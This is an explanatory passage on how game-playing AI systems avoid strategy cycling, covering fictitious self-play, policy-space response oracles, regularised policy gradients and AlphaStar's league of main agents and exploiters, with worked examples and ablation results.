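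### From single moves to whole games

Poker presents another difficulty because players make a series of decisions. Fictitious play treats each complete plan for the game as one option, and a plan has to specify what to do in every possible situation. With 20 yes-or-no decisions, there are $2^{20}$ plans, or just over a million. A policy that stores a probability for each decision needs only 20 numbers.

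Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, worked out how to run fictitious play on those numbers instead. The difficulty is in averaging the policies. Suppose policy A bets 10% of the time and always folds if the opponent then raises, while policy B bets 90% of the time and always calls the raise. A player who picks one of them at random before each game will fold to a raise 10% of the time, not 50%, because A bets so rarely that when the player faces a raise, there is only a 10% chance that it is using A. Heinrich and colleagues' exact method therefore weights each policy by how likely it is to reach the situation. In Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game with six cards, this method reliably got much closer to equilibrium than an earlier one with simpler averaging.

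The exact method must still work through every state of the game in every round. A second method, fictitious self-play, learns from sampled games instead. Each player uses reinforcement learning to approximate a best response to its opponents' average policy, and supervised learning (learning to reproduce examples) to approximate its own average policy. The method can converge without perfect best responses, as long as the errors shrink over time.

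The exact method was clearly better in six-card Leduc, but sampling did better in a larger game based on the last betting round of Texas hold'em. Heinrich and colleagues report that, with realistic assumptions about the players' cards, sampling reached an exploitability of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while the exact method was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. Exploitability here is the sum of what a best responder could win in each seat.

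### Two networks and two memories

These methods stored the average policy in a table. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced the table with neural networks. In their method, neural fictitious self-play, each player has two:

- The best-response network learns by reinforcement from a memory of recent games against the other player.
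- The average network learns to imitate the player's own past best responses, which it draws from a second memory.

At the start of each game, the player picks the best-response network with 10% probability and the average network otherwise. Only moves by the best-response network go into the second memory, so a player that always used the average network would never generate new best responses to imitate.

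The second memory is finite, so the player must discard some moves. It uses reservoir sampling, which gives every recorded move the same chance of still being in the memory, whatever its age. If the memory holds 2 million moves and the player has recorded 20 million, each has a 10% chance of still being there.

In Leduc hold'em, neural fictitious self-play approached equilibrium and reached an exploitability of 0.06. Heinrich and Silver compared it with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method. DQN's policy remained highly exploitable, as expected, because it doesn't randomise and good poker requires randomising. They also trained a second network to track the average of DQN's past play, but that average didn't approach equilibrium either. They attribute this to DQN learning only from games its current policy plays, which cover a narrow range of situations and change abruptly. An average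 policy changes more slowly and so provides steadier data.

The best evidence that memory matters comes from another test, in which training diverged when the reservoir was replaced with a sliding window that kept only the most recent moves. The rest of the method was the same, so discarding old moves was enough to make training fail, at least in this small game.

They also tried limit Texas hold'em, which people actually play. Their program lost to the top three entries from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition by about 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. A player who always folds would lose 750, so these results are respectable for a program that started with no poker strategy. But they are weaker evidence for fictitious play itself, since close matches against three opponents don't establish low exploitability. The program also used a modified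 reservoir that favoured newer moves, and in these matches it always chose the average network's most likely action instead of randomising.

### OpenAI Five's mixture of opponents

Many developers skip the average policy and include some old versions among the opponents. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the five-a-side video game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. OpenAI included the past versions to prevent "strategy collapse", in which a network forgets how to handle a wide range of opponents because a few strategies are enough to beat its immediate predecessor.

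OpenAI didn't draw the old versions equally often. Each stored version $i$ had a quality score $q_i$, and its probability $p_i$ of being the next past opponent was proportional to $e^{q_i}$. New versions joined the pool every ten iterations with the highest score then in it. When the current network lost to version $i$, the score stayed the same, and when it won, the score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}$$

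Here $N$ is the number of stored versions. Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for some versions being sampled less often. On average, a version's score falls in proportion to how often the current network beats it, so the old versions it beats least often are sampled most. AlphaStar's league used a related rule called prioritised fictitious self-play.

Berner and colleagues call their approach "similar in spirit" to fictitious play, but Robinson's theorem doesn't apply to it because they kept the latest policy instead of the average, and the latest version's share of the games stayed at 80% instead of shrinking. In rock-paper-scissors, this mixture wouldn't stop the cycling. If the latest version plays rock, paper earns at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 against the mixture, whatever the old versions play. Rock earns at most 0.2, and scissors loses. So if every new version is a full best response, the next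 one plays paper, just as in plain self-play.

Dota 2 is different because one policy can contain many skills. A network can learn to defend against an early attack without forgetting how to play long games, and occasional games against old versions penalise it for losing either skill. This probably explains why playing 20% of games against old versions can help in practice, though it isn't guaranteed to. OpenAI Five later won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though 29 teams found ways to beat it. These results reflect the whole system, including an enormous amount of computing power, so they don't show how much the old opponents contributed.

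### Opponents that can't die out

In a population under natural selection, types that do badly can disappear, as scissors did in the earlier league of 100 models, leaving paper to take over. Types can't die out this way in fictitious play, because every past move carries the same weight as a move from the latest round. Old scissors moves still count against paper even if nobody has played scissors for thousands of rounds.

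Selection in fictitious play determines only which policies enter the record. A policy enters by being the best response at the time. After that, its results against the current learner neither add nor remove copies of it. Payoffs are still frequency-dependent, but the frequencies come from the whole history of play rather than from which policies are doing well now.

OpenAI Five's scoring rule is a little closer to natural selection, because versions that keep losing are chosen as opponents less often. But a win doesn't produce copies of the winner, and every stored version keeps some chance of being chosen again. Gazelles can lose their defences against predators that died out long ago, but a model that trains against its past versions still faces the old threats and does worse in training if it loses its defences against them.

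## How do policy-space response oracles build a population of opponents?

Fictitious play weights all past policies equally as opponents, including weak ones and duplicates. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) instead use match results between the stored policies to decide how often each one appears as an opponent. The idea comes from the double oracle method, which H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003 for planning against an adversary. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response.

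Double oracle begins with a few of each player's options and treats them as a small game of their own. It then repeats three steps:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the small game.
2. For each player, search the full game for the best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy.
3. If a best response earns more than the player's current strategy, add it to the small game. If neither does, stop.

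When the method stops, neither player can do better by switching to any option in the full game, so the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. The method always stops in a finite game, because every round before the last adds at least one new option. It may stop early, since a game with a million options may have an equilibrium that uses only a handful.

### From options to neural networks

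Games such as poker have far too many options to search. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used neural networks as the options and reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses. Their loop runs as follows:

1. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average scores in a payoff table.
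2. Compute a meta-strategy for each player from the table.
3. Train a new network for each player, drawing its opponent from the other player's meta-strategy before every game.
4. Freeze the new networks, add them to the store, and repeat.

Each network in step 3 therefore has a fixed objective, and the opposition changes only between rounds.

Suppose a developer runs this loop on rock-paper-scissors, starts with rock alone, and uses a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table as the meta-strategy:

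| Stored policies | Meta-strategy | Exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | always rock | 1 | paper |
| rock, paper | always paper | 1 | scissors |
| rock, paper, scissors | a third each | 0 | nothing gains |

Exploitability doesn't fall in the second round. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between them is to always play paper, which loses every game to scissors. Exploitability can even rise. If scissors beat paper by 2 points instead of 1, exploitability would go from 1 to 2 to 0.

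Yet the population did improve in the second round. A player who mixes one-third rock with two-thirds paper loses at most 1/3 a game on average, whatever the opponent does, and no other mixture of the two has a lower exploitability. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this minimum the population exploitability in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. It can't rise when the developer adds a policy, because all the old mixtures remain available. Here it starts at 1 with rock alone, then falls to 1/3 with paper added and 0 with scissors. But after the second round the developer can't tell from the payoff table that this mixture is the safest, because scissors isn't in the table yet.

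### One loop, several training methods

Lanctot and colleagues pointed out that several older methods are the same loop with different meta-strategies:

| Opponents' meta-strategy | Method | Policies added after rock |
|---|---|---|
| newest stored policy only | self-play against the previous version | paper, scissors, rock, paper… |
| all stored policies equally | fictitious play | paper, paper, paper, scissors… |
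| Nash equilibrium of the payoff table | double oracle | paper, scissors, then stop |

Self-play against the current version also fits this procedure if all the weight goes on the network still being trained. The opponent then changes during step 3.

A best response to an equilibrium may work only against the few policies that the equilibrium uses. To prevent this, Lanctot and colleagues proposed projected replicator dynamics, a meta-strategy that applies the replicator equation to the payoff table but keeps the probability of each of the $K+1$ policies at or above $\gamma/(K+1)$. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and 11 policies, each one appears in at least 3.6% of games. The equation changes only how often the learner meets each stored policy and doesn't copy any networks.

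"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" tested a parallel version of PSRO on laser tag in a simple grid world. For comparison, it also trained pairs of agents by ordinary reinforcement learning, several times with different random seeds. When these agents were matched with partners from different runs, their average reward fell by 34% on one map and 72% on a larger one, because they had adapted to the habits of their own training partners. With the PSRO version, the drops were 5.5% and 15%.

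In Leduc hold'em, PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first, but neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest this is because neural fictitious self-play learns an average for each decision, whereas PSRO picks one complete policy before the game. However, PSRO won more against fixed opponents.

### Training against opponents a policy already beats

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a variant called rectified Nash. For each policy that the equilibrium uses, it trains a successor only against opponents that the original policy beats or draws with. The successor to a policy that resembles rock, for example, trains against policies that resemble scissors and gets better at beating them, without having to compromise to defend itself against paper. The aim was for policies to specialise in different strengths, so that the population would cover more of the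 game.

Their measure of diversity is the average score between two policies drawn from the equilibrium, with losses counted as zero. If $p_i$ is policy $i$'s probability and $A_{ij}$ is its score against policy $j$, then

$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \max(A_{ij}, 0)$$

For rock, paper and scissors, three of the nine ordered pairings are wins, so $d = 1/3$. If one policy beats all the others, the equilibrium uses only that policy and $d = 0$, however many weaker policies the population contains. Rectified Nash did better than the other population methods in Balduzzi and colleagues' two test games.

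But a policy that trains only against opponents it beats or ties may never learn to fix its weaknesses. Suppose we add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that wins 0.4 points against each of the other three. The best policy is now to play it every time. Starting from rock, rectified Nash adds paper and then scissors as before. Rock's next successor trains against rock and scissors equally often. Against them, rock earns 0.5 on average and the fourth move earns 0.4, so the successor also plays rock. The same happens with paper and scissors, so the method never adds the fourth move. Ordinary double oracle would add it immediately, because it earns 0.4 against the equal mixture of all three moves, while each of those moves averages zero.

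### What the loop costs

The payoff table grows quickly. In a symmetric two-player game, 100 stored policies make 4,950 pairings, so at 1,000 games per pairing the developer must simulate almost five million games to fill the table. In general, the table for $n$ players with $K$ policies each has $K^n$ entries, or a million for three players with 100 policies each.

*Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulating games was the main bottleneck in PSRO's running time. Its version of PSRO limits how many policies it keeps as opponents. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) removed the payoff table by adjusting the mixture of opponents while the new policy trains against it. The paper reports a 50-fold speed-up on Kuhn and Leduc poker with similar exploitability, but both are very small games.

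Estimation errors also affect which policies the loop trains next. With 1,000 games per pairing and scores of 1 or −1, chance can shift a table entry by about 0.03. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) compares several ways of estimating the table. Its runs all began with the same policies, but the populations diverged after the first round.

Reinforcement learning may also fail to find a best response. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with Nash equilibria still converges in finite games if training always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. In practice, though, finding no improvement doesn't prove that the population has reached equilibrium.

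The loop may also need many policies. For example, suppose each player picks a whole number from 1 to 100, and the higher number wins, scoring 1 if it is exactly one higher and 0.5 if the gap is larger. Choosing 100 is the best policy, but the best response to 1 is 2, the best response to 2 is 3, and so on. Double oracle starting from 1 adds the other 99 numbers in order. Fictitious play does no better, because the best response to an equal mixture of 1 to $k$ is $k+1$.

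Zhang and colleagues proved that no meta-strategy based only on the payoff table avoids this problem in every game. For any such rule and any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ options where the loop either never reaches equilibrium or needs all $N$ policies. They also showed that the choice of opponents sometimes causes the problem. In one family of 100-option games, whose equilibrium uses a single policy, a given rule has to add the other 99, while a rule with access to the full game's payoffs would finish within three rounds. Developers of large games don't have those payoffs, so they must estimate the missing information.

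### Global PSRO

Global PSRO, Zhang and colleagues' method, trains several candidates and tests how much each would improve the population before it adds any. In each round, it does the following:

1. Choose one mixture of stored policies in the usual way and several more at random.
2. Train a response to each mixture, using one network that takes the mixture as an input.
3. For each response, estimate what the population exploitability would be if the response joined the population.
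4. Add the response with the lowest estimate, together with the opponent trained to exploit the resulting population.

The main test was Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid simultaneously for prizes. With 13 cards and 154 million training steps, Global PSRO reached an estimated population exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with Nash equilibria and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. All methods used the same number of training steps, and Global PSRO's total included the steps it used to test candidates. Global PSRO's advantage largely disappeared when it picked candidates at random, so the selection step seems to matter.

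These figures are averages of only four runs, and they measure the quantity that Global PSRO tries to minimise. In Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because in such a small game the stored policies soon represent the full game well.

### Best responses written as code

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the loop but replaces reinforcement learning with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes each new policy as a computer program. The model's prompt contains the game's rules and either the opponents' code or a description of how they play. In one version, the model writes a single program per round. In another, it gets up to ten attempts to revise a losing program. A third version uses AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly modifies programs and favours those that score well.

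They tested the resulting policies on matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors. The opponents were 43 hand-written programs, many of which have patterns that a good player can detect and exploit. The following table shows three methods' average scores (wins minus losses) and their average losses to whichever program did best against them:

| Method | Average score per match | Loss to the worst opponent |
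|---|---|---|
| Code, with revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Code, with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |

A player who threw at random would average about zero, so PSRO with neural networks did worse than random play here. When the language model received no information about its opponents, its programs averaged 135.3 but lost by 614.2 to their toughest opponent. The model could therefore write programs that beat simple ones without that information, but it needed the stored population to make its programs hard to beat.

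Developers can also read the code to see how a policy works. The best program combined 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next throw and gave far more weight to those that had recently been right.

Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's training data probably included strategies for rock-paper-scissors. In repeated Leduc hold'em, AlphaEvolve's policies again beat neural PSRO, but the test used only three opponents, too few to show that the policies have low exploitability.

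### Does the learner need a stored population?

Developers can also stop the cycling by changing the objective. Suppose each player in the $xy$ game also pays a penalty for moving away from zero, so that the first lowers $xy + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha x^2$ and the second raises $xy - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha y^2$. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y - \alpha x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x - \alpha y$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2 + y^2) = -2\alpha(x^2 + y^2)$$

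The pair now spirals into the equilibrium. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.1, the squared distance shrinks by about 1% per step, whereas it grew by 1% without the penalty. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation.

The penalty happens to pull towards the equilibrium here. If the payoff were $(x-1)(y-1)$, the equilibrium would be at $(1, 1)$, but training would settle at about $(1.09, 0.89)$. The developer can correct this by centring the penalty on the point where training settled and training again. Each repetition reduces the remaining error to about a tenth.

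DeepMind's DeepNash, which reached human expert level at the board game Stratego in 2022, works on this principle. Stratego players hide the identities of their pieces, so self-play can easily cycle. DeepNash trains against itself, without a population of opponents, and is penalized for straying from a reference policy that is updated periodically.

Magnetic mirror descent, a simpler method from 2023, updates a policy $\pi_t$ by this rule:

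$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi}\, q(A) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

Here $q(A)$ is the value of action $A$, and KL measures how much two policies' probabilities differ. The first term favours high-value actions, the second keeps the policy near a reference policy $\rho$, and the third limits the size of each step. If $\rho$ gives every action the same probability, the second term rewards the policy for staying random.

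Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that a related method approaches an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. Their guarantee applies to the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last.

### A test with 7,000 training runs

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that standard reinforcement learning software already has similar components. Policy gradient methods adjust a network's action probabilities directly to raise its average score. PPO, one of the most common, limits the size of each update and can include a bonus for randomness. Researchers had mostly used PPO as a weak baseline in games with hidden information, but they had perhaps set the bonus too low.

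Rudolph and colleagues compared seven methods, including PSRO, neural fictitious self-play, PPO, magnetic mirror descent and the algorithm behind DeepNash. The five test games were Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish, compared with 936 in Leduc hold'em. The researchers wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in these games, so they didn't have to rely on trained opponents.

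They tried 50 settings of each method on each game with three random seeds, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the five best settings for each method and game with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

PPO and the two other policy gradient methods did best overall in both exploitability and direct matches. Neural fictitious self-play and DeepNash's algorithm matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO usually did much worse, though it sometimes found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex. The policy gradient methods did best with entropy bonuses between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software range from 0 to 0.01. These results support self-play with strong regularisation, but not plain self-play.

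The fixed number of steps probably hurt PSRO, which has to divide them among many networks. Rudolph and colleagues found that training each network for about 20 times as many episodes made PSRO worse in all four games where they tested this, presumably because the steps then allowed for fewer policies. Even in an exact calculation without neural networks, 512 rounds of fictitious play left an exploitability of 0.29 in one version of tic-tac-toe, while a standard alternative got below 0.001.

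Rudolph and colleagues don't claim that their results are conclusive. Four of the games are similar, they tested only the original version of PSRO, and all the methods might have kept improving after 10 million steps. Their PSRO also trained its best responses with DQN, so the comparison partly reflects the difference between DQN and PPO. Zhang and colleagues used PPO inside every version of PSRO they tested, but they didn't compare any of them with regularised self-play. Agents for these games can be trained in minutes or hours on ordinary hardware, so the results can't show whether AlphaStar needed its league.

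Later results are mixed. *NashPG* (2025) reports that PSRO and neural fictitious self-play often converged more slowly than a new regularised method, and in some games ended up worse. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PSRO and PPO agents that had trained against each other were about equally fragile, since trained exploiters beat both in roughly nine out of ten games or more. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) describes a game in which PSRO got closer to equilibrium than a regularised method. Players in that game have to mix many actions from a continuous range. PSRO can keep adding new actions, whereas the regularised method had a fixed number of components to mix.

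In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) compared the two approaches in a simple fighting game. One learner trained against its past versions and more often faced those that beat it. It beat the regularised learners in direct matches, but opponents trained to exploit it did not do significantly worse than those trained to exploit PPO. McDonald and colleagues only lightly tuned the methods and don't claim that any is better in general.

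McDonald and colleagues also found a possible drawback of regularisation. The game has a powerful attack that requires a player to hold a button for 15 steps and then release it in a particular direction. Random play does this about 0.001% of the time. One PPO version briefly learned the attack and then lost it, and they suspect that a larger bonus for randomness would make such moves even harder to learn. A stored population can preserve a rare skill only if some policy has already learned it, and the learner that trained against its past versions hardly ever used the attack either.

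## How does AlphaStar's league work, and what did each part add?

AlphaStar uses a stored population of opponents and a penalty for straying from a reference policy, the two remedies for cycling described so far. DeepMind also added exploiters, which train to find weaknesses in other models and don't need to be strong against everyone. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the design and reports what happened when parts of it were left out.

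StarCraft II is a war game in which both players act at the same time. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gathers resources, builds a base and trains an army. Players see only what their own units can see. A player who loses every building loses the game, usually after about ten minutes. AlphaStar has around $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and it takes thousands of actions before learning whether it has won.

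### Starting from human games

DeepMind first trained one network per race to imitate humans by predicting their next action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then trained these networks further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. On average, the resulting networks ranked above 84% of human players.

DeepMind then trained the networks with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It used two methods to keep the networks close to human play. The first was a penalty, using the KL measure from the previous section, that grew as a network's action probabilities moved away from the imitator's. The second applied only to the main agents. In some games, a main agent received a summary of the strategy in a human game, including the first 20 units and buildings, and earned extra reward for following it.

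Vinyals and colleagues illustrate why this was necessary with a network that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose, so training on wins and losses will make it stop building them. It is very unlikely to discover by chance the long sequence of actions that makes aircraft worthwhile.

### Twelve learners in three roles

DeepMind then trained 12 learners side by side for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The learners regularly added snapshots of themselves to the league, which contained almost 900 by the end. The roles differ mainly in their opponents and in when they save and reset:

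| Role | Opponents | Saves a snapshot | Resets to the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | 35% current main agents, 50% all snapshots, 15% snapshots that cause it trouble | every 2 billion steps | never |
| Main exploiter (3) | current main agents, or their snapshots if it is losing badly | when it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | after every snapshot |
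| League exploiter (6) | all snapshots | when it beats every snapshot in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | with 25% probability after each snapshot |

Each learner processed about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. A main exploiter therefore had at most about 22 hours to find a weakness before it was reset to a model that imitated humans. League exploiters were reset after four snapshots on average.

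A main exploiter can specialise in a single trick, such as an early attack that would fail against a prepared opponent. After the exploiter resets, its snapshot stays in the league, so the main agents keep facing the trick and have to learn and remember a counter to it. If a main exploiter wins fewer than 20% of its games against the current main agents, it spends half its time playing their older snapshots, which are easier to beat. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can counter.

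A main agent plays 15% of its games against old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters. If there are none, it plays those games against current main agents instead. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of the three roles, implements this by first looking for a main exploiter's snapshot that beats the main agent in more than 70% of games. If it finds none, it looks for an old main agent that the current one beats in fewer than 70%.

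Exploiters expose the main agents' flaws, and DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) compares them to friends who help a player practise. Exploiters get the same reward for winning as main agents do, though, and none for a main agent's progress. They help the main agents only because DeepMind chose the exploiters' opponents and used snapshots of the exploiters in the main agents' training.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

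Ordinary fictitious self-play draws all snapshots equally often, so a strong learner spends much of its time on opponents it nearly always beats. AlphaStar uses prioritised fictitious self-play, which depends on the learner's win rate $x$ against each snapshot. If $x_j$ is its win rate against snapshot $j$, then the probability of playing that snapshot next is

$$P_j = \frac{f(x_j)}{\sum_k f(x_k)}$$

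The default weighting is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favours the opponents that beat the learner most often. A larger $p$ makes the preference stronger. The alternative is $f(x) = x(1-x)$, which favours opponents near the learner's level. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use it, because a learner that loses every game gets little information about which moves were better.

For a learner with win rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 against three snapshots, the rules divide its games as follows:

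| Rule | Snapshot it beats 90% of the time | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $(1-x)^2$ | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| $x(1-x)$ | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The default rule also changes what the learner is trying to achieve. Suppose the set of snapshots stays fixed for a while. Games against snapshot $j$ push the learner's weights in the direction $\nabla x_j$, so the average push is in the direction

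$$\sum_j (1-x_j)^p\, \nabla x_j = -\nabla \left[ \frac{1}{p+1} \sum_j (1-x_j)^{p+1} \right]$$

Dividing by the sum of the weightings changes the size of the step but not its direction, so the learner descends a fixed loss, the expression in square brackets. By the argument about gradient flow, these games therefore can't make it cycle until the set of snapshots changes. With $p = 0$, this loss depends only on the average win rate, as in fictitious self-play. As $p$ grows, the learner's worst result matters more.

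For example, suppose a policy wins 90% of its games against nine snapshots and 10% against a tenth, for an average of 82%. If it played all ten with equal probability, it would meet the tenth in one game out of ten. With $p = 2$, it meets that snapshot in 90% of games. Its loss is about 0.25. A policy that wins 75% against all ten has a lower average but a loss of only 0.05. Exploiters' snapshots are often rare opponents of this kind, which a learner could ignore if it only had to maximise its average.

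This doesn't guarantee the whole league will avoid cycles, because the set of snapshots keeps growing and main agents also play each other. But main agents play up to 65% of their games against snapshots, compared with 20% for OpenAI Five. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) likens league training to PSRO with a main agent that never stops training. That agent has to beat every agent in the population, whereas a PSRO learner faces only the mixture its meta-strategy selects.

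### How much did the exploiters help?

Vinyals and colleagues measured what each part contributed by training smaller versions of the system on one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss. They stopped training after 10 billion steps, which would take a learner a little over two days at the full system's speed. They then rated the main agents by having them play a fixed set of test agents, with 11,000 games for each rating.

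| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

A given rating gain means a lower win rate here than it would in chess, because DeepMind's Elo formula uses $e$ where the chess formula uses 10. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to a win rate of about 67%, compared with 84% in chess. An approximation that the paper gives alongside its formula yields 76%.

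Relative population performance compares two whole leagues. If $P_{AB}$ is the table of win rates for league A's players against league B's, then

$$\mathrm{RPP} = \mathrm{Nash}(P_{AB})^{\top} \, P_{AB} \, \mathrm{Nash}(P_{BA})$$

Each league plays its equilibrium mixture of players, and the result is how often league A wins. A league that contains only rock scores 0% against a league of rock and paper, because the second league can always choose paper. If a draw counts as half a win, rock's average against the two members would be 25%, which understates how easily it can be beaten. The exploiters' large effect on this measure suggests that they mainly made the leagues harder to exploit, which was DeepMind's reason for including them.

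The comparison has some weaknesses. If each learner had 10 billion steps, the leagues with exploiters used more computing power in total. The test agents included 20 early league exploiters from the full run, so a league that trained with league exploiters may have been better prepared for the test. The runs were also so short that a main exploiter that never reached the 70% threshold would have completed only two full attempts in 10 billion steps, so the results may understate what exploiters contribute over 44 days.

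### Self-play made the agents strong, and old opponents stopped them forgetting

Vinyals and colleagues also compared four ways of choosing opponents, this time with main agents alone. They measured forgetting as each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1143 | 69% |
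| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1273 | 70% |
| Plain self-play | 1519 | 46% |
| Half prioritised, half plain self-play | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced nearly the highest rating, but on average at least one past version beat the current agent in more than half their games. Agents trained only against past versions did better against those versions but were much weaker overall, presumably because they played fewer games against opponents at their own level. Mixing the two methods fixed the weakness against past versions without lowering the rating.

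Prioritisation added 130 points when the agents trained only against past versions. The table doesn't show how much it adds when self-play supplies half the games, because no test mixed plain self-play with ordinary fictitious self-play.

### Human data made the largest difference

The biggest effects came from the human games. An agent trained without any human data had a rating of 149, below the 418 of the easiest built-in computer opponent. The imitator had a rating of 936 before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning starting from the imitator raised the rating only to 1020 when there was no penalty for moving away from it. Adding the penalty raised the rating to 1400, and adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1540.

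The penalty added 380 points, more than the 284 from both kinds of exploiter combined. These numbers depend on the order in which the parts were added, so they aren't a strict ranking. But they fit the later finding by Rudolph and colleagues that the right penalty or bonus can make self-play work well in games with hidden information. AlphaStar's penalty also keeps the agent trying strategies that humans already know to be good.

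DeepMind limited the agents to 22 actions in any five seconds so that they couldn't win by superhuman speed. When the researchers doubled this limit, the agents' rating fell from 1540 to 1411. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training on controlling units precisely instead of learning a range of strategies.

Exploiters also started from the imitator and returned to it when they reset. Competition then selected and refined strategies that came largely from human players, so the league did not discover StarCraft from scratch as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go from random play.

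### Did the league avoid going round in circles?

In the full 44-day run, the main agents kept improving against the league as a whole. At each stage, DeepMind calculated a Nash equilibrium among all the players so far, and it put most of the weight on recent ones. Player 40, for example, was part of the equilibrium from its creation on day 20 until day 25, when newer players had completely overtaken it. If the league had been cycling, old players would have become useful again.

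The results of games between snapshots also support this. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, groups of three players in which each beats the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that included an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters have more snapshots, but that explains only part of the difference. If a quarter of the snapshots were main agents and cycles were equally common everywhere, main agents alone would account for about one cycle in 64 instead of one in 15,000.

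A league can look stable because none of its agents has found the strategy that would beat it. DeepMind therefore tested the main agents against separately trained agents that followed 17 hand-picked strategies, such as building aircraft early. Over training, the main agents won more than half their games against a steadily growing share of these strategies. This is better evidence of general strength than results within the league, although the held-out agents were trained in a similar way and their strategies came from human play.

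The main exploiters also won less often over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. I think this is weak evidence. The main exploiters started again as imitators after each reset, while the main agents kept all their training, so the exploiters would probably have won less often later in the run even if the main agents still had serious weaknesses.

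### What the games against humans tested

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service, using anonymous accounts. AlphaStar played through a camera view like a human's, with limits on its speed. The final version reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. An earlier version, which DeepMind showed in January 2019, had beaten two professionals under looser restrictions.

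Each race's final agent played only 30 games on Battle.net, against opponents chosen by the matchmaking system. Those opponents didn't know who they were playing, so they had little chance to study AlphaStar and plan against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, one of the professionals who lost to the earlier version, said in DeepMind's post that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

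A fixed agent can't learn from a defeat, so an opponent who finds a weakness can keep using it. The exploiters looked for such weaknesses during training, but each main exploiter had less than a day to succeed. AlphaStar's high rank therefore shows that it was strong against ordinary human play, but not how well it would do against someone who specialised in beating it.

### A smaller copy settled on two early attacks

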